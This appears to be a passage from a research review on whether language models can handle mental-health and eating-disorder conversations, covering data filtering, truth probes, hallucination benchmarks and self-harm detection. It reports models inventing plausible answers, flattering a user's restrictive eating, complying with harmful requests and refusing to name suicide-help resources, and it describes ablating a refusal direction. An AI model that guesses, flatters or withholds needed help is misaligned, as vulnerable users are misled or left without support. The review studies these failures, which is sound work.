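Li and colleagues think a model that has seen plenty of toxic text forms a more distinct internal pattern for it. They measure how far the pattern for one feature, such as toxicity, overlaps with the patterns for others as

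$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's internal activity, scaled to length one. At 0 the feature is independent of all the others, and at 1 it coincides with one of them. In a toy model, the overlap for a rare feature fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. A developer can suppress a distinct pattern without disturbing much else, whereas suppressing an entangled one damages unrelated abilities.

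However, strong steering made the model with 10% 4chan text much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average penalty per token rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual next token fell from about 7% to 4%. Weak steering barely affected its predictions, and the model still produced less toxic output than the clean model did with the same steering. Steered models became more toxic again when the share of 4chan text went above 10%.

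The main weakness of this experiment in the student's case is that the rating tool checks for insults, hatred and similar language. A warm, polite reply that encouraged her to keep eating less would probably receive a low score.

### Replacing harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model goes along with a harmful request, which is closer to a chatbot's behaviour. They rated web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5, then compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on all of the text and one trained only on text rated 0. In further versions, they reintroduced information from less safe pages in other forms. They had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages to explain the risks, turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and added articles explaining why such requests are wrong. In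 the last version, they placed warning markers within unsafe text.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers | About 8% |

Deleting the unsafe text made the model slightly worse, while text that explained or refused harm made it much better. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The markers also let them steer the output. As the model writes, the software can compare several possible continuations and drop the half most likely to be followed by a warning marker.

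The percentages in the table describe the models at one stage of training. All of them had been through post-training that included refusing harmful requests, and immediately afterwards almost none complied with any. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and they lost much of this protection, especially the models with ordinary pretraining. A company that gives a general-purpose model extra training to make it a wellbeing coach may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

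*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested whether timing matters. They trained models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten pages and refusals, which they did from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With the usual method of picking tokens, the models fresh from pretraining were safest when the additions began after 20% or 60%, and least safe without them. When the software used the warning markers to avoid harmful continuations, adding the text from the start worked best. Models that got the additions earlier also saw more of them in total, but quantity can't fully explain the results, because the model that saw the most wasn't the safest under the usual method.

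This work gives only limited support to Maini and colleagues' finding. It uses the same data and model design, and it compares deletion with replacement, so it adds no new evidence on whether deleting web text is worse than leaving it alone. The conclusion that deletion is worse rests mainly on the five-point gap between 38.8% and 43.8%. Deletion alone does not seem to have helped on these tests, but it is less certain that it does harm.

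Together, the experiments support a causal link at the first stage of training, since adding abusive text made the untreated model more abusive. They don't support the idea that a finished chatbot's behaviour simply reflects the quality of its training text.

### Why deletion may work for facts but not for attitudes

One experiment in which deletion worked very well seems to contradict all this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that lacked specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They searched the training text for telltale terms, and in one version used a second program to check the flagged pages. The stricter version, without this check, removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on one form of a test of this knowledge,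 yet performed normally on unrelated subjects. Even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, they still fell short of an unfiltered model.

As a possible explanation, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model cannot easily work out precise scientific knowledge without seeing the small number of documents that contain it. They suggest that a model can pick up a tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, almost anywhere because it requires no precise knowledge. They also tested models from Maini and colleagues' project, and filtering did not consistently make those models harder to retrain for harm.

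The student's case illustrates this distinction. Some communities share specialised advice on hiding an eating disorder or making it worse, and a filter might keep much of that out of a model. The reply she received praised her self-control, repeated a popular misconception about weight and took her side against her flatmate, but contained no specialised advice. A developer would have to delete a good part of popular culture from the training data to remove the sources of such a reply, and the model would still tend to agree with her.

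A filter may also remove text that a chatbot needs. Pages that help people recover from an eating disorder use many of the same words as pages that encourage one, and FineWeb contains nearly as many responsible pages about self-inflicted harm as harmful ones. A filter that searched only for keywords could delete both kinds. Mendu and colleagues built a small program to tell them apart, and GPT-4o had also labeled as harmful 88% of the pages that the program flagged for self-inflicted harm. However, the experts' sample showed that GPT-4o's labels are doubtful.

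Deleting text from the training data also doesn't affect what a model reads during a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on the missing subject well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A chatbot could presumably use harmful dieting advice in the same way, from a page that it looked up or a user pasted in.

None of these experiments tested mental health support. They measured abusive language, compliance with harmful requests and knowledge of biology, in models far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots. Refusals helped a great deal in Maini and colleagues' tests, but a chatbot that flatly declines to talk to someone in despair may leave that person worse off. Mendu and colleagues planned to train a model on their filtered pages, but had not done so when they published. A direct test would train one model on text that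 includes pages promoting self-harm and extreme dieting, train another on the same text without those pages, and give both the same post-training. Clinicians would then grade the models' replies to messages like the student's, without knowing which model had produced each reply.

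## Can a language model tell true statements from false ones?

Research doesn't support the belief that asking someone whether they are thinking about suicide will put the idea into their head, and crisis services encourage friends and relatives to ask. But because the belief is so common, a program that had only learned to predict text might well repeat it.

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, which tests models for this kind of error with 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Larger models are better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. At the time, these results were good evidence for step 3 of the clinicians' argument, that models cannot tell true statements from false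 ones.

The 2021 TruthfulQA results are much weaker evidence now. Most of the models tested had only been pretrained, and later chatbots are far better at judging plain statements. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* describes a Stanford-led study of 24 models, in which the most recent ones were more than 90% reliable at telling true from false. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have also been online for five years, so a model may have learned them from its training text.

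A high score on a test of true and false statements doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. The model might label a false belief about suicide as false only because many health websites do, and then repeat it in a conversation that reads more like a forum. Researchers have therefore looked for a more stable sign of truth inside the models.

### How researchers find a truth direction

A language model processes a sentence in successive stages of calculation called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. A truth direction is a pattern in these numbers that differs between true and false statements.

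Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They start with simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the numbers at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. Then they fit a probe, a simple classifier that sees only the recorded numbers:

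$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Smith and colleagues' recall formula, $h$ is the recorded list, $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list. The fitted $w$ is the truth direction. The language model itself doesn't change.

The important test uses statements unlike those the probe was trained on, because a probe trained on statements about cities might have learned something about place names rather than truth. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means that the probe rates every false statement above every true one.

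Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, first checked that a probe couldn't create the pattern by itself. On statements about animals, probes scored 1.0 with the real Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a copy whose weights were random, so the pattern must come from training. The researchers then trained probes on plain statements about six subjects and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Australia". The probes failed on all six subjects with an older model, Llama 2 7B. The probes worked on four subjects with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the most capable model tested, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues used a lenient threshold, counting any score above 0.5 as success, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

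A probe might still be reacting to the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared an influential earlier set of truth probes with a classifier that saw only the letters and words of each statement, without using a language model. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, this text-only classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so the probes' success there shows very little about whether they detect truth. But when Garg trained the classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance, while the published probes reached 97% on the same test. Wording can't easily explain that result, which is some of the best evidence that models hold a signal about truth that carries over from one subject to another.

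### How mixed text could produce a truth signal

Pretraining doesn't label statements as true, so it isn't obvious why a truth direction should exist. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one forms because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second, so training it to predict text rewards it for keeping track of truth.

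They tested this idea in an artificial world. Each training example paired two subjects with an attribute each, such as a country with its capital. In a share $\rho$ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. If the number of possible attributes is very large, a model that works out which kind of example it is reading lowers its average penalty on the second attribute by

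$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit when half of the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even that was enough. With 99% true examples, a small model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 steps an internal separation between true and false examples appeared quite suddenly.

The separation also appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. (An even simpler model, with some of its parts fixed in advance, did develop the separation from true examples alone.) This fits Li and colleagues' finding that some exposure to toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal pattern for toxicity. A developer who removed every falsehood from the training text might end up with a model worse at recognising falsehoods.

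The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually mark events that an article presents as not having happened. An accurate report about a cancelled strike and an abandoned march would count as two falsehoods, so the clustering may reflect how journalists cover events that didn't happen more than it reflects unreliable articles.

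A bigger problem for mental health is that these signals may track common belief rather than truth. In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often appears with the subject. Bao and colleagues likewise warn that their probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept. This distinction doesn't matter for the location of Paris, but a probe that followed popular opinion would mark as true the common myth that asking about suicide is dangerous. None of these experiments tested misconceptions about mental health separately.

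### Where truth directions stop working

A probe fitted at the wrong layer can fail completely on negated statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, because they had learned a pattern that depended on whether the sentence contained "not". Probes in the middle layers did not have this problem.

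Instructions can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. Chatbot operators put instructions before every conversation, so a probe fitted on statements alone could give misleading readings in a real product.

Probes did worst on statements that require several steps. One of the harder tasks used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The model could place each city in its country, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the model held some information about whether these sentences were true, but in a different direction. In arithmetic, probes also worked well on single sums and much less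 well on sums with two or three operations.

Most statements that matter in mental health support are of the harder kind. Whether someone "is well enough to manage without support this month" depends on several facts about that person and how they combine. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of two to nine billion parameters, and larger models may well do better. Their harder sentences were also longer, which may account for part of the drop. But the high scores come from statements about capital cities and chemical symbols, so they may not apply to clinical judgements.

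### Holding a truth signal and acting on it

A model can encode whether a statement is true and still produce falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that pretraining encourages this by rewarding a model that detects a false passage for continuing it with more falsehoods. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks, and the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A message with several mistaken beliefs about an illness might have a similar effect, although post-training probably weakens it in chatbots.

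The researchers partly reversed the effect by steering, as Li and colleagues did with toxicity. At one layer, they added three times the difference between the average activity for true statements and for false ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading sentences. The truth direction therefore influences what the model writes, at least for simple facts, and developers could try using it to make answers more accurate.

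How much they could gain depends on whether the internal signal contains information that the model's answers don't. Some results suggest that it does. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a simple model fitted to the language model's internal activity with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

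Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report much larger gains. They used 50 TruthfulQA questions to find a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, then used it to choose answers to the other questions. Across five small models, this method was right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer whose wording the model rated most probable. That is a weak baseline, because a chatbot doesn't answer questions by rating the wording of each option separately. Armstrong and colleagues also interpret the TruthfulQA direction as separating measured answers from overconfident ones, so it may partly favor cautious wording. A direction learned from school science questions improved the TruthfulQA results by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

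The advantage disappeared in the test most like ordinary use. A model generated five answers to each trivia question, and researchers used the direction to select one. The selected answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's ordinary answers. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%.

Internal activity also adds little in fairer comparisons. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted errors from everything measurable in the output, then added internal activity. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, this raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for one model and 0.0040 for another, though it was already close to the maximum. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.0289 and 0.0596. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal activity improved predictions of correctness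 by at most three percentage points over predictions from the question alone, which was within the noise. The paper sensibly explains that the model itself determines whether to decline a question, so that decision must leave a trace inside it, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model may hold no trace of that.

A truth probe could still serve as a filter. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions and kept only those answers a probe rated as probably true. Accuracy rose from 55% to 64%, but by the same figures, nearly two thirds of the wrong answers passed the filter. An error rate of 36% would be unacceptable in advice to someone in distress, though current chatbots start from far higher accuracy than this small model.

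### How often models guess

A model that lacks a fact can respond "I don't know" or make up an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, invented a plausible title for the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a local clinic accepts self-referrals may also get a plausible made-up answer. Post-training can make such answers more likely if it gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", because guessing can then raise the score but never lower it.

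Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this habit with AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original test as 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, one of which is health. What the company calls the hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

so it covers only questions that the model failed to answer correctly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

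Leading models' rates now differ widely. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

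A model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. So even the most accurate model usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A low rate isn't proof of knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of just 8%.

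The questions are deliberately hard, and the model must answer them from what it has learned, without looking anything up. Most people who ask a chatbot about panic attacks or sleep ask much easier questions, so a far smaller share of those answers should be wrong. The gap between 4% and 59% also shows that current models can decline to guess, and that whether a chatbot does so depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

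### Beliefs that are real but mistaken

Someone who offers support has to keep track of what a person believes and feels, as well as the facts. A person can believe something false but cannot know it, because knowing something requires it to be true. If a man thinks his neighbours are sending him coded messages, he is probably wrong, but he does believe it and his fear is real. Clinicians generally try to acknowledge the belief and the distress without confirming that the messages exist, because agreeing may strengthen the delusion and flatly contradicting him may end the conversation.

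Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user states a belief and asks about it, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. When the belief was false, models that were good at judging facts tended to deny that the user held it. Science Media Centre Spain and Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) describe a later version of this work, which tested 24 models.

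In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave 10 open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, and phrased the belief in 18 ways. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the statement was false. In the five largest models, accuracy on false beliefs was 18 to 48 points lower when the user was "100% confident" than at lower levels of confidence. People usually hold delusions with great certainty, so these errors are likely to be common in conversations about delusions, where they matter most.

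The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. In about 43% of the samples, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true, which was not what it had been asked. When it did this with a false statement, it answered correctly 25% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. Adding an instruction about fact-checking greatly changed accuracy on false statements.

| How the user put the belief | No instruction | Told to check the facts | Told not to check the facts |
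|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models could evidently do the task, but often answered a different question. But an operator shouldn't simply tell a wellbeing coach not to check facts. Nguyen and Salim warn that this instruction could also suppress corrections that users need, and a model already prone to sycophancy might then go along with the coded messages. A chatbot has to do both jobs at once, which this test didn't measure. The test also used single multiple-choice questions about ordinary facts and included none of the closed models behind the most popular chatbots, so it provides little evidence of how often those chatbots mishandle a real delusion.

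### What remains of the clinicians' claim

Several models contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones for simple facts, and it carries over to new subjects in ways that wording can't explain. The strict version of step 3, that models contain no such signal, is therefore wrong. Blease and Torous's 2023 claim that models lack the capacity to judge the quality of web text is also too strong, because recent models assess plain statements well.

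Language models do not reliably keep false statements out of their replies. Sometimes they have no usable signal of whether a statement is true, sometimes they fail to act on the signal they have, and in many cases they guess when they could decline to answer. This claim is strongest for judgements that combine several facts about one person, and for myths that most people believe, where the signal may follow popular opinion. It is weakest for well-documented facts about common conditions. A clinician who tells patients that a chatbot "can't tell true from false" is overstating the case, but would be right to tell them that a confident answer may be a guess and that its wording may not show this.

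## Can a language model tell a safe reply from a harmful one?

Whether true advice is safe depends partly on who receives it. For example, in *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It recommended eating somewhat less, moving more and tracking progress regularly.

A man in his fifties whose doctor has told him to lose weight could benefit from this advice. The researchers also imagined a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia and was still in therapy. For her, cutting back and measuring her body are habits that treatment tries to break, and the advice could set off a relapse. A model judge, a language model that grades replies against a written standard, gave the reply 5 out of 7 for safety when it had no information about the user. When it was given the girl's profile,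 the score fell to between 2 and 3.

Nothing in the reply was false for a general audience, so even a perfect truth probe would not have flagged it. The reply did tell people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only after all the advice.

To help the girl, a chatbot would have to recognise that she might be in danger, judge which reply would be best for her, and give that reply. In step 4 of their argument, the clinicians claim that models cannot tell what is safe to say to the particular person asking. They treat the three tasks as one, but a model can do well at one and badly at another.

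### When the deciding fact is missing

The girl's question contained no sign of anorexia. Kempermann and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro similar questions about health and money. The health answers averaged about 5 out of 7 for safety when the judge had no profile of the user, and about 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable person.

The true gap may be smaller, though the girl's case doesn't depend on its exact size. The judge's instructions allowed it to take off a point for users with many difficulties, which could account for up to half of the drop. No clinician checked the judge's scores.

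Users can supply the missing facts themselves. When the researchers added five facts about the person to the question, scores for highly vulnerable users rose slightly, from about 3 to almost 4. For questions about diet, the five facts people said they were most likely to mention were also the five that professionals considered most relevant. This is encouraging, but people were predicting their own behaviour, and someone with an eating disorder may hide it or not see it as an illness. The test also used single messages, so the chatbot could not ask for missing facts.

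The fact that determines whether a reply is safe may also have come up much earlier. Suppose a student mentions that her flatmate is worried about how little she eats, spends an hour getting help with an essay, and then asks for ideas for a light lunch. The first message is usually still in the model's input, but it may not affect the answer. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), a model became more likely to acknowledge the danger as the user disclosed more risk factors over a conversation.

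Giving a model more context doesn't always make its replies safer. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how details a chatbot remembers from past conversations can make a harmful request look legitimate.

### Changing one part of the message at a time

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of context more systematically in *Food Noise & False Safety*. They built 11,712 messages about food, each combining a context with a request. The context was either neutral, such as "I want to eat well", or risky. In risky contexts, the user disclosed an eating disorder or framed the request in a way that might mislead the model, by claiming to be a specialist doctor, saying that a doctor had told them to ask the chatbot, or asking on behalf of a friend.

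Neutral requests included asking for meal suggestions and questions such as "Can I eat butter?" Risky requests were for a highly restrictive meal plan or for permission to eat something that isn't food. The researchers also varied the user's gender and the name of the disorder.

Three open models from 2024, with seven to nine billion parameters, answered every message once. The researchers gave them no operator instructions and turned off the randomness. A program sorted the replies by whether the model refused. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. In the table, "refused" is the share of all replies that were full refusals, and "unsafe" is based on the clinician's ratings of 21 to 23 sampled replies per model in each row.

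| Context and request | Qwen refused | Qwen unsafe | Gemma refused | Gemma unsafe | Llama refused | Llama unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 0% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 0% | 71% | 2% | 71% | 16% | 71% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 46% | 91% | 94% | 0% | 46% | 43% |
| Both risky | 70% | 68% | 83% | 0% | 97% | 39% |

Gemma refused almost everything once the user mentioned an eating disorder, but it seldom refused a risky request from someone who hadn't. Qwen often gave advice even after the user mentioned one.

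The clinician rated all 60 full refusals in the sample as safe, but only 93 of the 208 replies that gave advice (45%). (The paper gives 45% as the share of all replies rated safe, but by its own counts that share is 57%.) She applied a strict standard, rating a reply unsafe if it could plausibly sustain restrictive or compulsive eating, even if it also recommended professional help. When someone with anorexia asks "Can I eat butter?", "yes" is true, but asking permission to eat is a form of reassurance-seeking that can keep the disorder going. A few replies (0.24% of all replies) opened with a warning to consult a specialist and then gave the diet advice anyway. These sounded cautious but were no safer, which is what the title means by "false safety".

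"Food noise" is a clinical term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. Pucci and colleagues counted words in the replies that might feed such thoughts, including terms for restriction, portions and "clean" eating. These made up about 9% of the words when both context and request were neutral, and between 0.5% and 3% when both were risky. The count is crude, because the word lists include ordinary foods such as broccoli, and much of the drop presumably came from refusals, which contain little about food. But it captures how much an ordinary answer dwells on control and restriction, which a count of refusals misses.

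Small changes in framing also affected the replies, though none of them should make a restrictive meal plan safer. Qwen gave advice more readily to users who claimed medical authority, while Gemma kept refusing. Llama refused 67% of messages from users who said they were men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. Safeguards seemed weaker for disorders with less familiar names.

Two features of the design limit what the percentages mean. Judging by the message templates, about ten in eleven risky requests with a neutral context concerned things that aren't food. A reply such as "No, don't eat that" appears to count as an answer and not a refusal, so the low refusal rates in that row are not alarming in themselves. The clinician's sample also wasn't typical of the whole set. None of its 45 Qwen replies to risky contexts was a full refusal, although the program classified about half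 or more of Qwen's replies to such messages as refusals overall. Her ratings show what kinds of advice are unsafe, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for all 11,712 messages.

### Do newer models notice more?

In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger open models on 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. Many questions contained the forum's jargon, which a well-informed reader would recognise as a warning sign. The researchers sent each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles, which varied in race, gender and body size. Most profiles also mentioned an eating disorder.

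A model judge checked each reply for seven kinds of harm and gave 0 points for high risk, 1 for medium and 2 for low. The safety score was the share of the 14 possible points:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{1}{7 \times 2}\sum_{k=1}^{7} s_k$$

High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. An explicit sign of an eating disorder raised the score by 10 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to one or two of the seven ratings improving by a step. So these models adjusted to danger when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from how the question was written. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) similarly reports that none of eight leading models that handle both images and text reliably inferred a user's hidden vulnerability from pictures and conversation alone.

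Body size made by far the largest difference among the traits that Wang and colleagues varied. They think the models may rely on a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. If so, other people with the same illness may get less protective advice.

### What a self-harm probe detects

A model might contain an internal signal of danger that its reply doesn't reflect, just as it can contain a truth signal and still produce a falsehood. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) tests for such a danger signal in four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers ran social media posts through each model and trained a probe at every layer to separate posts labelled as self-harm from other posts.

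On one collection of 600 posts, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. On another collection of 400 posts, which contains more figurative language, they reached only 0.70 to 0.82. The best results came from layers at or very near the end of the model.

The researchers also calculated a self-harm direction for each layer $\ell$:

$$d_\ell = \frac{\bar a_\ell^{+} - \bar a_\ell^{-}}{\lVert \bar a_\ell^{+} - \bar a_\ell^{-} \rVert}$$

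Here $\bar a_\ell^{+}$ is the model's average activity for self-harm posts and $\bar a_\ell^{-}$ is its average for the others. The direction changed a lot between the early and late layers, so a monitor fitted to one part of a model would probably fail in another.

Even very small models contain information that separates most self-harm posts from other posts, but this does not amount to recognising danger. The probes missed posts that used metaphor, and they wrongly flagged mental health campaigns, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. They were evidently reacting partly to vocabulary. In the smaller collection, the comparison posts contained no sensitive material, so a probe could score well just by detecting an upsetting subject. The study also did not compare the probes with a text-only classifier, a check that Garg's work on truth probes showed to be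 important.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests have performed poorly on unfamiliar text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they were more than 98% accurate on the kind of data they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new kinds.

Even a better probe would leave most of the problem unsolved. It might flag both a woman who writes that she stopped hurting herself ten years ago and a man who is afraid he will hurt himself tonight, but they need very different replies. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros didn't have the models reply to the posts, so their results are no evidence of how a chatbot would reply.

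### How much guidance the judgement takes

Even doctors find it hard to decide which text is harmful. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to write down rules for this, sorted 452 Korean online posts by their likely effect on readers. Its five categories were illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated to suicide. Most earlier research had estimated the risk to the person who wrote the post.

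"Potentially harmful" meant that a post might trigger self-harm in some people but leave others unaffected or even help them, as a vivid personal account can. The medical professionals put 163 posts in this category, more than a third of the collection and more than in any other category.

Park and colleagues began with Korea's suicide prevention law and a monitoring team's documents, but found some definitions unclear or overlapping. In each of three rounds, medical professionals labelled real posts, discussed them with the researchers and revised the guidance. The final version described 25 subcategories with examples. Two experts then agreed fairly well on the main category, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third expert helped settle the remaining cases.

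The researchers gave GPT-3.5 varying amounts of this guidance and scored its labels with macro F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives each category equal weight. The model scored 18.9 when given only the names of the five categories and 35.8, still a poor score, when given the full descriptions. GPT-4 did better, with an F1 of 77 at identifying illegal or harmful posts.

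Current models would very likely beat these scores, but someone would still need to decide what counts as harmful. Psychiatrists needed several rounds of argument to decide this for single posts, before anyone had tried to write a reply.

### From recognising danger to giving a good reply

Language models can be very good at recognising an eating disorder when asked directly. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-5.4 was given a short written case of a restrictive eating disorder and asked what was wrong. It identified an eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its answers, whether the patient's weight was low, average or higher, and always recommended specialist treatment. Clinicians identified an eating disorder in 16% to 47% of their answers. The review also covers evidence that chatbots reinforce eating disorder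 behaviours when they reply to forum posts. A forum user may describe the same symptoms as a success and ask how to continue, rather than ask what is wrong.

A model may even comply with a request that its internal activity distinguishes as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared a model's internal activity at two points: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. At the first point, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model later refused them. At the second, requests clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

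To test whether these patterns affected the output, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the activity along the harmfulness direction, the model's answer changed from no to yes. When they shifted it along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed no, although the same shift made the model refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. A chatbot can therefore refuse a message it represents as harmless or comply with one it represents as harmful. But the harm here is in the request, and the girl's question about losing weight would presumably look harmless at both points.

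Refusing to answer isn't always safe. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites an earlier RAND test in which ChatGPT declined to name online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that simply redirecting people to a factsheet may not work, especially if they are isolated.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) separated recognition from response most directly. They gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In some runs they added labels describing what the post expressed. In others they added a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging the disclosure, checking immediate safety and connecting the person with help. A model judge then checked each reply for 29 possible faults.

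Without any additions, the most common fault was inattention to what the person had disclosed. Some models also refused to engage, apparently because of the same internal direction that makes them refuse harmful requests. In two models, the researchers removed that direction $d$, scaled to length one, from the internal activity $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The models then refused less, but their replies were not reliably safer and in several cases were riskier. Adding the labels had a similar effect, but the protocol consistently reduced both faults and refusals. The same team helped write the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so some of the improvement may reflect overlap between the two. But if recognition had been the main obstacle, the labels alone should have helped much more than they did.

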